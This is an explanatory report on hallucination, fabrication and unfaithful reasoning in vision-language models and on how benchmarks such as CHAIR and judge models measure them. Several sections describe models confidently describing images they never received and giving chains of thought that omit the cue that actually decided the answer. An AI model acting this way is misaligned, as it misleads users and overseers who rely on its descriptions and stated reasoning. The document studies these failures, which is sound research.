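# Hallucination, fabrication and unfaithful reasoning in vision-language models, and how they are measured

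## How a model answers questions about a picture

A vision-language model is a language model that takes images as well as text and answers in text. A user can give it a photo and ask what the photo shows, or how many people are waiting at a bus stop. Its answers can mislead in three ways. The model may report something the image does not show (hallucination), describe an image it never received (fabrication), or give reasons that misreport the image or were not how it reached the answer (unfaithful reasoning).

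A user shows a model a photo of an empty bench with a bicycle parked beside it and a poster of a dog on the wall behind, then asks who is sitting on the bench. The correct answer is "Nobody, the bench is empty." A likely wrong answer is "A man is sitting on the bench next to his bicycle", because people write about benches mostly when someone is on them, a parked bicycle suggests a rider, and the word "who" hints at a person. Following the photo through the model helps explain how it can give the wrong answer even though it has the photo.

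### From pixels to words

Most vision-language models have three parts. A vision encoder, which is a neural network trained on images, turns the picture into a grid of vectors (lists of numbers), each describing mainly one patch. A connector converts those vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model then reads the converted vectors, now called visual tokens, together with the tokens of the question. (A token is the unit a language model works in. For text it is a word or a piece of one.)

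The encoder in Google's Gemma 3 cuts an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches, then averages neighbouring patches until 256 visual tokens remain, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). Each token covers a square of 56 by 56 pixels, so a dog on a distant poster might fill only a few of them. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL keeps more detail. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a small two-layer network that merges each two-by-two block of features into one token. An image of the same size becomes 784 tokens by the formula in *VTCBench* (2025).

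Some models depart from this plan. Fuyu-8B has no pre-trained vision encoder and feeds lightly transformed pixel patches straight into the language model (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models*). Older models called dual encoders embed image and text separately and pick the best-matching pair. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanVQA*, contrast these with the models this report covers, in which one language model processes the image and question together and writes the answer.

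It writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which in simplified form is

*p*(next token | visual tokens, question, answer so far).

The model picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the answer and repeats the step. *Vision Inference Former* (2026) gives the same expression for the standard design. The *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) points out that this differs little from ordinary language modelling, except that some of the tokens in the stream are visual and training scores the model only on the text it predicts. Nothing in the expression ensures that the answer depends on the visual tokens. The model has to learn to use them, and it can learn to do so well for some questions and badly for others.

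The model's next word also depends on the answer so far, which can lead it into an error. Suppose the picture shows an empty bench and the model has already written "Sitting on the bench is a". No noun can make the sentence true, whatever the visual tokens contain, and the most natural continuation is a word for a person.

### The language prior

The language prior is the set of probabilities that the model would give if the visual tokens were removed from the expression above. Those probabilities come from text statistics alone.

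This prior is strong partly because a model has processed a great many sentences about benches before it is trained on its first photo of one. The Qwen team started from a trained language model, trained only the connector on about 67 billion tokens, and then trained the whole model on roughly two trillion more, a mixture of image and text data. Bai and colleagues note that image-text data remain far scarcer than the text used to train language models.

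Researchers noticed early that some questions about a picture can be answered without looking at it. *VQA* (2015), which introduced a widely used set of questions about images, gave the example of a banana's colour, for which "yellow" is a good answer. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (2017) reported that some models overwhelmingly answered "2" to questions beginning "how many" and "white" to questions about colour. As one remedy, *Making the V in VQA Matter* (2016) paired each question with two similar images that call for different answers. Every model tested did significantly worse on this balanced set.

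Newer tests edit images to contradict expectations. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, added a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo and a third leg to birds, among other changes, and asked five leading models of the time to count. The models scored 100% on the unmodified images but averaged 17.05% on the altered ones, where 75.7% of their answers matched the answer expected for the ordinary object. Models have improved since. On a 128-question test set from the same benchmark, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *BaseRSI*, measured 50.8% for GPT-6 Luna, 62.8% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 74.7% for Qwen3.8-27B. The size of the gain is uncertain because the question sets differ.

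Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, ran a cleaner version of the experiment. They built 554 pairs of images that differ in one count, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. Sixteen models, mostly with reasoning switched off, averaged 91.6% on the ordinary images and 49.5% on the altered ones, while people scored 97.5% on the altered ones. Exactly the usual number was given in 77% of the errors, which would have been more scattered if the models were simply bad at counting. The models gave the usual count in 64–67% of cases when a part had been removed and in 22–36% when one had been added. This difference is relevant to the empty bench, where the right answer depends on noticing that something is missing. *ReactBench* (2026), which deletes objects from images, lists a scene or nearby objects that usually accompany the missing object among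 the causes of false reports.

Is this really a prior about *language*? Alzahrani and colleagues replaced the subject's name in the question ("parrot" became "animal") and found almost no change, which suggests that recognising the parrot in the image sets off the expectation. Vo and colleagues, on the other hand, added the subject's name to the altered images and saw accuracy fall by a further two to six points. Both can be true, since a model can recall the same fact after recognising a thing or after reading its name. Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *SABRE*, use the broader term "world priors" for learned expectations about familiar objects and scenes, and tests with altered images probably measure that broader thing. (Their own headline figure, an average of 22.6% across six frontier models, needs care. They kept only items that Gemini 3.5 Flash had already failed, so it describes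 a deliberately hard selection and not how often models err on unusual pictures.)

The highest score on the ordinary images in *CounterCount*, 96.9%, belonged to Claude Sonnet 5, which then managed 47.5% on the altered ones.

When the image agrees with the prior, a model that guesses from the prior gives the same correct answer as a model that uses the image. High accuracy alone therefore does not show that a model used the image.

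### Chain of thought

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The Qwen team, for instance, released Qwen3-VL in plain and "thinking" variants and trained it on long examples of such reasoning.

Reasoning tokens join the answer so far through the mechanism already described, and every later token depends on them. The photo can influence the final answer directly, through the visual tokens, and indirectly, through what the reasoning has stated about the photo. Reasoning that first locates the bench and then checks the seat makes the model more likely to answer "nobody". If the reasoning opens with "a man is resting on the bench", that error carries into every later step.

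Reasoning helps against the prior, but only modestly. When Alzahrani and colleagues enabled thinking in four models, with a limit of 16,384 tokens, multiple-choice accuracy on altered images rose by 3.8 points. Vo and colleagues found that accuracy on a subset of their questions rose with the length of the reasoning to about 40%, then declined. This second result is a correlation, and harder questions may lead to longer reasoning.

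### Reference labels and the COCO images

Scoring an answer requires a record of what the image contains. Human annotations, called reference labels, provide this record. For objects, they come most often from COCO (Common Objects in Context). Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014), in *Microsoft COCO*, collected 328,000 images of everyday scenes and had crowd workers mark the objects in them. Eight workers checked each image for each category, and a category counted as present if any of them marked it. Later stages removed false positives. People also wrote five captions for each image.

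The team chose 91 categories but released labels for only 80. It left out the other 11, including hat, shoe, window, door and mirror, because they were too numerous, too ambiguous or too rare. It also excluded what vision researchers call "stuff", meaning things without clear boundaries, such as sky or street. For the bench photo, the labels would list a bench and a bicycle. They would not cover the wall or the poster, so they could not be used to check a model's claim that the wall had a window. They might or might not include the printed dog. "Dog" is one of the 80 categories, but Lin and colleagues observed that even expert annotators often disagree about whether an object is present, partly because they understand the categories differently.

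The labels also have gaps. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, re-annotated the 5,000 COCO validation images and counted 51,487 objects, up from 36,781 in the original labels. Part of the increase comes from groups that the original annotators had marked as one crowd. In a separate check of 600 images, experts found that the original labels missed 13.1% of the visible objects. Many of the unlabelled objects are small. If a benchmark tests only whether an image contains a chair, an unlabelled chair doesn't affect the score as long as another chair in the image is labelled. But if the only chair is unlabelled, the benchmark counts a correct report of it as a hallucination.

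### Precision, recall, F1 and the false-positive rate

Suppose a model answers 100 questions of the form "Is there a … in the image?", half about objects that the reference labels list and half about objects that they do not. These counts are invented:

| | Model answers "yes" | Model answers "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Object in the labels (50) | 45 true positives | 5 false negatives |
| Object not in the labels (50) | 15 false positives | 35 true negatives |

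A "yes" to "Is there a person?" about the bench photo belongs with the 15 false positives.

Precision is the share of "yes" answers that are correct, 45 / (45 + 15) = 0.75. Recall is the share of the objects present that the model reports, 45 / (45 + 5) = 0.90. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or about 0.82, and falls towards the lower of the two when they differ widely. The false-positive rate is the share of absent objects that the model reports as present, 15 / (15 + 35) = 0.30. This is the closest of the four measures to what people usually mean by hallucinating an object.

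F1 can be misleadingly high for a model that answers "yes" to everything. On these questions, such a model would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, giving an F1 of 0.67 despite a false-positive rate of 1. Bai and colleagues report that models tend to answer "yes" even when "no" is correct, and they link this to training data with few examples of refusals or denials. Precision also depends on the mix of questions. If the number of absent objects rose from 50 to 450, a model with a recall of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.3 would produce 135 false positives instead of 15. Its precision would fall from 0.75 to 0.25, while its recall and false-positive rate would stay the same.

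Errors in the labels affect all four figures. *RePOPE* (2025) relabelled the COCO images behind one yes-or-no benchmark and found more mistakes among the "yes" labels than among the "no" labels. The new labels considerably changed the ranking of models by F1.

### Judge models

A free-form answer is harder for a program to check than a "yes" or a multiple-choice letter, because the same answer can be worded as "nobody", "the bench is empty" or "I see no one there". Researchers therefore often use a judge model, a model that grades another model's output.

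*Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical set-up. Its judge receives the question, the model's response and a rubric that describes the correct answer and the answer the prior suggests. It does not receive the image. The judge grades the response as correct, biased (it follows the prior) or other. For the bench photo, the rubric would list "nobody" as correct and "a man" as biased, and the judge would only need to compare the response's meaning with those two answers.

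A judge that sees only text can be no better than its rubric or reference answer. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (Singla, Garg and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote questions and answers about 540 images. Human reviewers corrected 42.8% of the answers in the hardest set, and a judge relying on the uncorrected answers would have marked many right responses wrong. Giving the judge the image reduces this dependence, but the judge is then also a vision-language model with its own language prior.

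## Hallucination, fabrication and unfaithful reasoning defined

A judge model can only check for the fault its instructions describe, and the same sentence can have different faults. A model might write "A man is sitting on the bench" when it has the photo, when it never received the photo, or when it followed a hint and did not mention it.

### The three failures on one photo

A model hallucinates when it has an image and asserts something that the image does not show. Given the photo of the empty bench, "A man is sitting on the bench" is a hallucination. So is "A dog is lying under the bench", which takes the dog off its poster. (Researchers disagree about whether some remarks on a supplied image are errors at all, and a later section covers those disputes.)

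A model fabricates when it presents made-up content as if it came from an input the model never received. Suppose a user asks who is sitting on the bench in a photo, but the photo fails to upload. Answering "A man is sitting on the bench" would be a fabrication, and so would "Nobody, the bench is empty", even though the bench in the photo is empty. The model should say that no photo came through. It may add that it would guess a man, because a guess labelled as a guess is not a fabrication. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) introduced the term "mirage" for the confident version, in which a model describes nonexistent visual input without expressing uncertainty or acknowledging an assumption.

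Reasoning can be visually or causally unfaithful. A reasoning step is visually faithful if its claims about the image are correct. A model violates this if it writes "The cyclist is standing behind the bench, so the seat is free" about a photo with no cyclist, even if it then correctly answers that nobody is sitting on the bench.

Causal faithfulness is agreement between the reasons a model states and the factors that produced its answer. Suppose a user shows a model a photo of an empty seat, asks who is sitting there, and adds "I'm fairly sure it's empty". The model writes "There is no one on the seat" and answers "Nobody", but it answers "A man" whenever the user leaves the remark out. The reasoning is unfaithful because it omits the remark, which decided the answer. Detecting this requires asking the question again without the remark, because the stated reasoning describes the photo accurately.

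### Two meanings of "faithful"

"Faithful" has two meanings when applied to chains of thought. In text generation, an output is faithful if the input supports it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) notes this older usage but, for reasoning, calls an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the process behind the answer. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) had already distinguished this second sense from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation, and argued that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. A chain of thought about a photo can be unfaithful in either sense, because it both describes the photo and explains an answer.

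Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025), in *Journey Before Destination*, use the visual sense of faithfulness. Their judge model splits a reasoning chain into steps, labels each as perception or reasoning, and evaluates only the perception steps. For example, it would check "A bicycle is parked next to the bench" against the photo, but not "Its owner is probably nearby", which is an inference. They treat whether the chain causes the answer as a separate question, noting that a model's internal features may lead directly to an answer that the chain only justifies afterward.

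*A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2025) offers a workable definition of faithfulness in the causal sense. It applies to cases where a cue has changed the model's answer. A cue is a hint added to the text or image that points to one answer but is irrelevant to the question. The chain is faithful only if it names the cue as a factor in the decision. It is unfaithful if it never mentions the cue, or if it dismisses the cue while the answer follows it. This definition covers only influences that a researcher has already identified, but it assumes less than the alternatives. For instance, editing a chain to see whether the answer changes assumes that the chain alone drives the answer, when a hidden factor could be driving both.

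Papers often blur the two senses. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) uses "visual faithfulness" for a causal requirement, that the visual information in the chain should be a sufficient and minimal cause of the correct answer. *SPD-Faith Bench* (Lv, Feng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "perceptual" from "behavioral" unfaithfulness and criticises earlier work for conflating perception with reasoning. But one of its two measures of "faithful reasoning" scores how well the chain matches the visual evidence, which is perceptual faithfulness.

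Visual unfaithfulness also overlaps with hallucination, since a false perception step is a hallucination in the reasoning. A separate term is useful because tests of the final answer miss it. Uppaal and colleagues found that a model's accuracy on perception tasks does not correlate with the rate of hallucination in its reasoning chains.

### How surveys classify the errors

Early surveys sorted hallucinations by what the description got wrong. In 2024 Bai and colleagues divided them into errors of category, attribute and relation. In a description of the bench photo, an invented man would be a category error, a wrong colour for the bicycle would be an attribute error, and a bicycle lying on top of the bench would be a relation error. Omissions are also mismatches between text and image, but the survey gives them little attention, partly because human judges care more about correctness than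 coverage. A description that left out the dog poster would not normally count as a hallucination.

Chen, Min and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection*, distinguish faithfulness hallucinations, which conflict with the input, from factuality hallucinations, which conflict with established knowledge of the world. They divide faithfulness hallucinations into object, attribute and scene levels, which group errors differently from the older categories. For example, Bai and colleagues classify miscounting bicycles as an attribute error, while Chen and colleagues classify it as an object-level error. Rates for "attribute hallucination" from different papers may therefore cover different mistakes.

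Faithfulness errors are also hard to separate from factuality errors. The survey's examples of factuality errors include a model that mistakes the Louvre for the Egyptian pyramids and one that calls lungs healthy when the X-ray shows COVID-19. Both answers contradict the image as well as world knowledge.

In their survey *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2025) base their taxonomy on parallels with errors in human language processing. They define hallucination broadly, including outputs that are factually incorrect, logically inconsistent or unfaithful to the input. "Logically inconsistent" would cover a reasoning chain whose conclusion contradicts its own steps, which Balasubramanian and colleagues study as a problem of reasoning.

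Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Distorted or Fabricated?*, sort hallucinations about videos by whether the clip contains visual evidence for the thing described. If a man gets up from a bench and the model reports that he sat down, the evidence is there but the model has the order wrong, which they call dynamic distortion. If nobody appears in the clip, the same report is content fabrication. They say that distortion often results from poor encoding of motion and time, and fabrication from weak visual grounding, which lets learned expectations or the soundtrack override the picture.

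In both of these cases the model has the video. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) likewise lists "factual fabrication" and "context fabrication" as kinds of hallucination. Anyone comparing results on "fabrication" needs to check whether the model had the input.

### Is inventing an input hallucination, deception or neither?

Asadi and colleagues argue that describing a missing image, which they call a mirage, is different from hallucination. On their account, a hallucinating model fills in ungrounded details within a valid epistemic frame, meaning that there is an image and the model gets part of it wrong. A model that describes a missing image constructs a "false epistemic frame", in which it proceeds as if the conversation included an image and bases the rest of the exchange on that assumption. They add that a mirage can contain a correct answer and coherent reasoning,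 even though neither is based on an image.

Their point about correct answers is stronger than their argument from frames. Checking for hallucination means comparing a statement with the image, while checking for fabrication means finding out whether the model received an image, regardless of whether the statement is true. The argument from frames is weaker because their own examples of ordinary hallucination include making up citations for an essay. An invented citation also presents a source that does not exist, so it is unclear why its frame is valid and the missing photo's is not.

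Chen and colleagues cite the psychological definition of hallucination, a percept-like experience without an external stimulus. A model's description of a missing photo fits this definition better than a mistake about a photo that is present. Their own definition, any inconsistency between the output and either the input or world knowledge, is also wide enough to include it. Whether to call this behaviour hallucination is partly a matter of choice, but either way it needs a different check from mistakes about a photo that is present.

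OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) puts answering questions about missing images under a third heading, "Deception", which it defines as a user-facing response that "misrepresents its internal reasoning or the actions it took". OpenAI removed the images from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts, and measured how often GPT-5.2 Thinking attempted an answer anyway. The same passage describes the model as more willing to "hallucinate answers" when images are missing.

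As written, this definition does not require intent. It compares a response with the model's reasoning and actions, and a mismatch is enough. In everyday speech, deceiving people usually means misleading them on purpose, so the heading suggests an intent that the test cannot establish. OpenAI also considers something close to intent when it interprets its results. On coding tasks that did not match the codebase, the model tended to write a whole codebase from scratch. OpenAI calls this arguably benign, because the model made a "good faith attempt" and did not falsely claim success.

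Taken literally, the definition fits some answers about missing charts better than others. If the reasoning contains "There is no chart, so I'll estimate" and the response is a plain "7", the response misrepresents the reasoning. If the reasoning describes the bars of a chart, the response matches the reasoning and could misrepresent only whether the model read a chart. The test counts an attempted answer in both cases. OpenAI attributes part of the problem to prompts with strict formats, such as "Only output an integer", which leave no room to report that the chart is missing. That explanation involves conflicting instructions and no aim to mislead.

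Deception, as OpenAI uses the term, is also different from causal unfaithfulness. OpenAI measures deception in real traffic with monitors that read the chain of thought, so it relies on the chain as evidence of the model's internal reasoning. Causal faithfulness concerns whether that evidence is accurate.

### The case for three separate problems

The argument for treating hallucination, fabrication and unfaithful reasoning separately is that each failure can occur without the others, and that a test for one misses the others.

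If the photo is missing and the model answers only "Nobody", this is fabrication alone, because there is no image for the answer to contradict and no stated reason to be unfaithful. If the model explains its answer by writing "I can see that the seat is empty", the reasoning is also causally unfaithful, because it cites an observation the model could not have made.

As an example of hallucination, suppose the model receives the photo but mistakes the dog on the poster for a real one. It writes "There is a dog on the bench" and answers "A dog". The observation and the answer are both wrong, but the chain is causally faithful because it reports the misperception that produced the answer. If the model had answered "A dog" with no chain, it would still have hallucinated, but there would be no stated reasoning to assess for faithfulness.

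Unfaithful reasoning can also occur when the model has the photo and answers correctly. The invented cyclist is a visual case, and the user's unmentioned remark is a causal one. Uppaal and colleagues show that the visual case occurs in practice, with models reaching right answers through false observations. They also show the reverse, in which a model gives an accurate description but then makes a logical mistake and answers wrongly.

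The second premise follows from how the tests work. Comparing final answers with reference labels would mark as correct the fabricated "Nobody" and the answers that followed the invented cyclist and the user's remark. Withholding the photo exposes fabrication but cannot show what the model gets wrong when it has the photo. Checking each step against the photo catches the invented cyclist but misses the influence of the remark. Asking the question with and without the remark catches that influence but does not establish whether the model describes the photo accurately.

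Training experiments offer some support. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) trained models to decline when the image is blank or belongs to a different question. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this cut the mirage rate on blank images from 74% to under 1%. Accuracy barely changed, from 56.2% to 56.7%, on HallusionBench, a benchmark that uses paired questions to test whether answers depend on the image. They also tested the reverse by training on a dataset that teaches models to reject false premises about valid images. The mirage rate across blank and mismatched images rose from 45% before this training to 74% after it.

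This is weaker evidence than it looks, because training transferred poorly even from one kind of missing evidence to another. A version trained on valid and blank images produced no mirages on blank images, but still produced them on 92% of mismatched ones. If poor transfer were enough to show that two problems are separate, blank and mismatched images would be separate problems too. The experiments do give developers a reason to test for each failure separately, since a fix for one may not fix another. OpenAI saw something similar between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, when attempted answers about missing images became more common while factual errors in ordinary conversations stayed about level.

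### Could one cause explain all three?

Someone could accept both premises and still object that the three failures are symptoms of a single fault, reliance on the language prior. On this view, the model relies on the prior both when it adds a man to its description of a photo and when it describes a whole scene without having a photo. If the prior has already determined the answer, a chain of thought that cites the photo misstates the reason for that answer.

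Several researchers lean towards at least part of this view. Uppaal and colleagues call language dominance the most common cause of hallucination. Asadi and colleagues hypothesise that models learn during training to ignore the image because relying on prior knowledge is the quickest way to get the right answer.

Ahmed and colleagues give that hypothesis a mathematical form. Let *Q* be the question, *V* the image and *A* the answer. The entropy *H*(*A* | *Q*) measures how uncertain the answer is to someone who knows only the question, and *H*(*A* | *Q*, *V*) how uncertain it is to someone who also has the image. The best possible model that ignores images has a higher training loss than the best possible model that uses them, and the gap is

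*H*(*A* | *Q*) − *H*(*A* | *Q*, *V*) = *I*(*A*; *V* | *Q*),

which is the information that the image adds about the answer. Suppose 90% of the training answers to "Who is sitting on the bench?" are "a man", 10% are "nobody", and the photo always settles the matter. Ignoring the photo then costs about 0.47 bits per question, compared with 1 bit if the two answers were equally common. The more predictable the answers are, the less training penalises a model for not using the image.

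The same paper, however, identifies a cause of fabrication other than the prior. Ordinary training data contain no missing or mismatched images, so training never rewards a model for declining to answer. This gap helps explain why the model gives a description instead of declining, while the prior may explain why it describes a man and not a giraffe. Adding blank images to the training data, with a refusal as the target answer, stopped the blank-image mirages without any attempt to change the prior.

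Fabrication may have more than one mechanism. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of two models to separate mirage-like answers, which stayed much the same when the image was removed, from answers to questions that the model declined without the image. The classifiers were right 75% and 72% of the time on radiology questions, compared with 57–68% on two other benchmarks. In the one model for which the paper reports this measure, the wording of the radiology questions made the correct answer less likely on average, so text alone seemed a poor explanation for the mirages. The researchers propose that some mirages come from textual biases and others from "spurious images", false visual content that the model builds internally.

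They present this as a hypothesis, and their evidence is correlational. Someone who thinks there is a common cause could also reply that a question calls up a false image through the same learned expectations.

Hallucination and causal unfaithfulness are harder to reconcile with the objection. *A Taxonomy of Confabulations and the Perception-Reality Gap* (2026) summarises earlier work that traces hallucinations to the training data, the vision encoder and the connector as well as the language model. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) describes a similar division in HallusionBench between "language hallucination", where the prior overrides the image, and "visual illusion", where perception fails. If the dog on the poster fills only a few visual tokens, a model may call it a cat even if its language prior didn't favour "cat".

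Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) tested for causal unfaithfulness in *Beyond What They Say*. They took 50 scenes of coloured polygons that Qwen2.5-VL-7B had described correctly and added marks to each image indicating that a wrong option was correct. The model chose the wrong option in 44 scenes, and in 40 of those its reasoning did not mention the marks. In one scene it reported a purple polygon as red. There is no reason to expect a red polygon from text statistics, and the marks were the only change to the image.

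The language prior probably contributes to all three failures, but it does not explain every case. Even if it did, hallucination would still differ from fabrication, because a hallucination is a false statement about a supplied image and a fabrication is a report on an image that was not supplied. A common cause would matter more for finding a remedy than for deciding what to measure.

### Six hard cases

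Some outputs fit more than one definition. The table gives the class that best describes the main fault and notes any overlap.

| Case | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A chart is missing, the prompt demands only an integer, and the model answers "7". | Fabrication | The number passes for a reading from a chart that never arrived. The strict format helps explain the answer but does not make it a reading. |
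| An all-black image arrives, and the model describes a man on a bench. | Fabrication | A black frame has no content to misread, so the case is equivalent to a missing photo. |
| A photo of a kitchen arrives by mistake, and the model reports a man on a bench. | Hallucination | The model has a picture, and the picture contradicts the report. Ahmed and colleagues would count this as a mirage, because the photo that the question concerns never arrived. |
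| A video shows an empty bench throughout, and the model reports that a man sits down. | Hallucination | The model has the video. Huang and colleagues call this content fabrication, which they treat as a kind of hallucination. |
| Marks in an image endorse "red", and the model reports a purple polygon as red without mentioning the marks. | Unfaithful reasoning (visual and causal) | The reasoning misreports the colour and omits the cue that changed the answer. The answer is also a hallucination. |
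| The reasoning correctly places a refrigerator farther away than a door, then concludes that the refrigerator is closer. | Unfaithful reasoning (causal) | The stated observations point to the opposite answer, so they are unlikely to have produced this one. Balasubramanian and colleagues call such chains "inconsistent". |

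## Counting objects in captions that are not in the image

One way to measure hallucination is to have a model describe an image, then count the objects it mentions that are not in the image. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) introduced a metric based on this idea, CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance). Researchers still use it, although its scores depend heavily on the length of the description.

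### How CHAIR works

CHAIR uses a program, not a judge model, to find the objects a caption mentions. The program splits the caption into words, turns plurals into singulars and looks up each word in a list of synonyms for the 80 COCO categories, so "player" becomes "person". It treats some two-word compounds as units, so that a hot dog does not count as a dog, and ignores words that match no category.

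CHAIR then checks the resulting objects against a list of what the image contains. This list combines the COCO object labels with the objects that people named in their five captions of the image. Rohrbach and colleagues used both sources because, with only one, CHAIR wrongly counted more objects as hallucinated. COCO annotators marked dining tables but not coffee tables, while caption writers call either one a table. Caption writers also leave out many objects that the annotators marked.

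There are two scores, one for objects and one for sentences:

CHAIRᵢ = hallucinated objects / all objects mentioned

CHAIRₛ = sentences with a hallucinated object / all sentences

Suppose a model describes the photo of the empty bench as "A bicycle stands beside a bench for people to sit on. A cat sleeps under the bench." Counting the bench once, CHAIR finds four objects: bicycle, bench, person and cat. The photo contains no person and no cat, so CHAIRᵢ is 2/4, or 0.5. Both sentences name an absent object, so CHAIRₛ is 2/2, or 1. CHAIR counts the person because it only matches words, even though the caption does not claim that anyone is there. Researchers disagree about whether such mentions should count.

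The captioning models of 2018 wrote single sentences, so counting sentences was the same as counting captions. For longer descriptions, *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) divides the number of captions with a hallucinated object by the total number of captions. *VIGOR* (2026) gives this as the standard definition. Under it, a ten-sentence description with one hallucinated object counts the same as one with ten hallucinated objects.

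### Good caption scores did not guarantee fewer inventions

In 2018 researchers mostly graded captions with metrics such as CIDEr, METEOR and SPICE, which compare a model's caption with captions people wrote for the same image. A model's caption can match these closely enough to score well and still name an object that isn't in the image. In one example from Rohrbach and colleagues, a model wrote "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench" about a photo without a bench. This caption got a CIDEr score of 0.87, while another model's caption, which mentioned only the woman and the phone, got 0.54.

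Between 7.4% and 17.7% of each model's captions contained a hallucinated object on the main test set. Models with better caption scores usually hallucinated less, but training a model directly to raise its CIDEr score could make hallucination worse. For one model, this training raised CIDEr from 107.6 to 117.2 and the share of captions with a hallucinated object from 8.4% to 13.6%. Training another model to write captions that could pass as human lowered its CIDEr score from 100.4 to 79.3 and its share of captions with a hallucinated object from 10.7% to 8.2%.

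The team also asked crowd workers to rate five models' captions of 500 images. CIDEr alone correlated at 0.28 with these ratings, and adding 1 − CHAIRₛ raised the correlation to 0.32. CHAIR therefore measured something that the raters cared about and CIDEr missed, though the gain was small.

The language prior also seemed to contribute to the errors, since models that hallucinated more tended to make errors that a text-only language model would have predicted. They most often invented a dining table, frequently after the words "sitting" or "top".

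### Longer captions, higher scores

Rohrbach and colleagues found no obvious link between caption length and hallucination, but their captions averaged about nine words, and vision-language models can write whole paragraphs. Li and colleagues gave five of these models two similar prompts, "Generate a short caption of the image" and "Provide a brief description of the given image". Each cell below shows the figure for the first prompt, then the figure for the second.

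| Model | Words per caption | CHAIRᵢ (%) | CHAIRₛ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl | 35.8 → 98.5 | 14.8 → 30.2 | 25.4 → 76.8 |
| LLaVA | 64.3 → 90.7 | 10.5 → 18.8 | 32.7 → 62.7 |
| MultiModal-GPT | 11.6 → 45.7 | 11.1 → 18.2 | 15.0 → 36.2 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 24.7 → 116.2 | 6.7 → 9.2 | 9.5 → 31.5 |
| InstructBLIP | 8.5 → 7.5 | 2.6 → 2.5 | 3.7 → 3.4 |

Changing the prompt reversed the order of LLaVA and MultiModal-GPT on CHAIRᵢ. InstructBLIP looks far better than the other models, but its captions were only about eight words long. *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* (2026) compared short and long captions from the same model and found that hallucination was about ten times higher in the long ones.

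Some of this increase in CHAIRₛ would occur even if the model made no more errors per object, because longer captions mention more objects. If each object mentioned has an independent probability *p* of being wrong, the probability of at least one error among *n* objects is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 5%, that is 14% for three objects and 40% for ten.

CHAIRᵢ would stay at 5% in this example, but in the table it also rises, so longer captions must contain a larger share of wrong objects. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* that hallucinated objects tend to come late in a caption. They suggest that models may infer further objects from those they have already named.

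### Saying less and erring less

A model can improve its CHAIR score by describing less. "There is a bench" would score a perfect 0 on the bench photo. *THRONE* (Kaul, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the extreme case of a model that names one correct object in an entire dataset and answers "A natural scene" for every other image, which also gets a perfect CHAIRᵢ of 0/1.

This is because CHAIRᵢ equals 1 minus precision and ignores recall, which is often called coverage in captioning. If the labels for the photo are "bench" and "bicycle", the two-sentence caption with the cat covers both, and "There is a bench" covers half. Without the coverage figure, the shorter caption looks better even though it omits the bicycle.

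Caption length can affect claims about methods for reducing hallucination. The method in *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (2026) lowered CHAIR, but it also cut the average caption from 61.1 words to 29.6 and recall from 0.78 to 0.70. When both the original and the modified model were limited to 64 tokens, CHAIRₛ still fell from 28.0% to 21.5%. The modified model's captions were shorter even under this limit, so brevity could explain some of the remaining improvement.

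CHAIRₛ alone can overstate an improvement, so it also helps to compare it with CHAIRᵢ. In tests from *Entropy-Gated Dynamic Rectification for Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), a method called VTI lowered CHAIRₛ from 53% to 36% and made captions 18% shorter, but CHAIRᵢ did not improve. The most likely explanation is that the model named fewer objects and got the same share of them wrong. The paper's own method nearly halved CHAIRₛ, to 29%, but lowered CHAIRᵢ only from 15.3% to 13.6%.

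Rohrbach and colleagues deliberately left coverage out of their 2018 metric, reasoning that captions are summaries and need not list everything. They also cited a study in which some visually impaired people preferred correct captions and others preferred fuller ones. This disagreement is a good reason to report separate figures for correctness and coverage, since no single weighting would suit everyone.

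The trade-off also appears in training. Ben-Kish, Yanuka and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Open-Vocabulary Caption Hallucinations*, found that rewarding a model for correctness alone or descriptiveness alone made its captions worse in the other respect, so they rewarded both. However, *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025), which reports recall and caption length beside CHAIR, describes a method that lowers CHAIR while maintaining recall.

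### Beyond eighty categories

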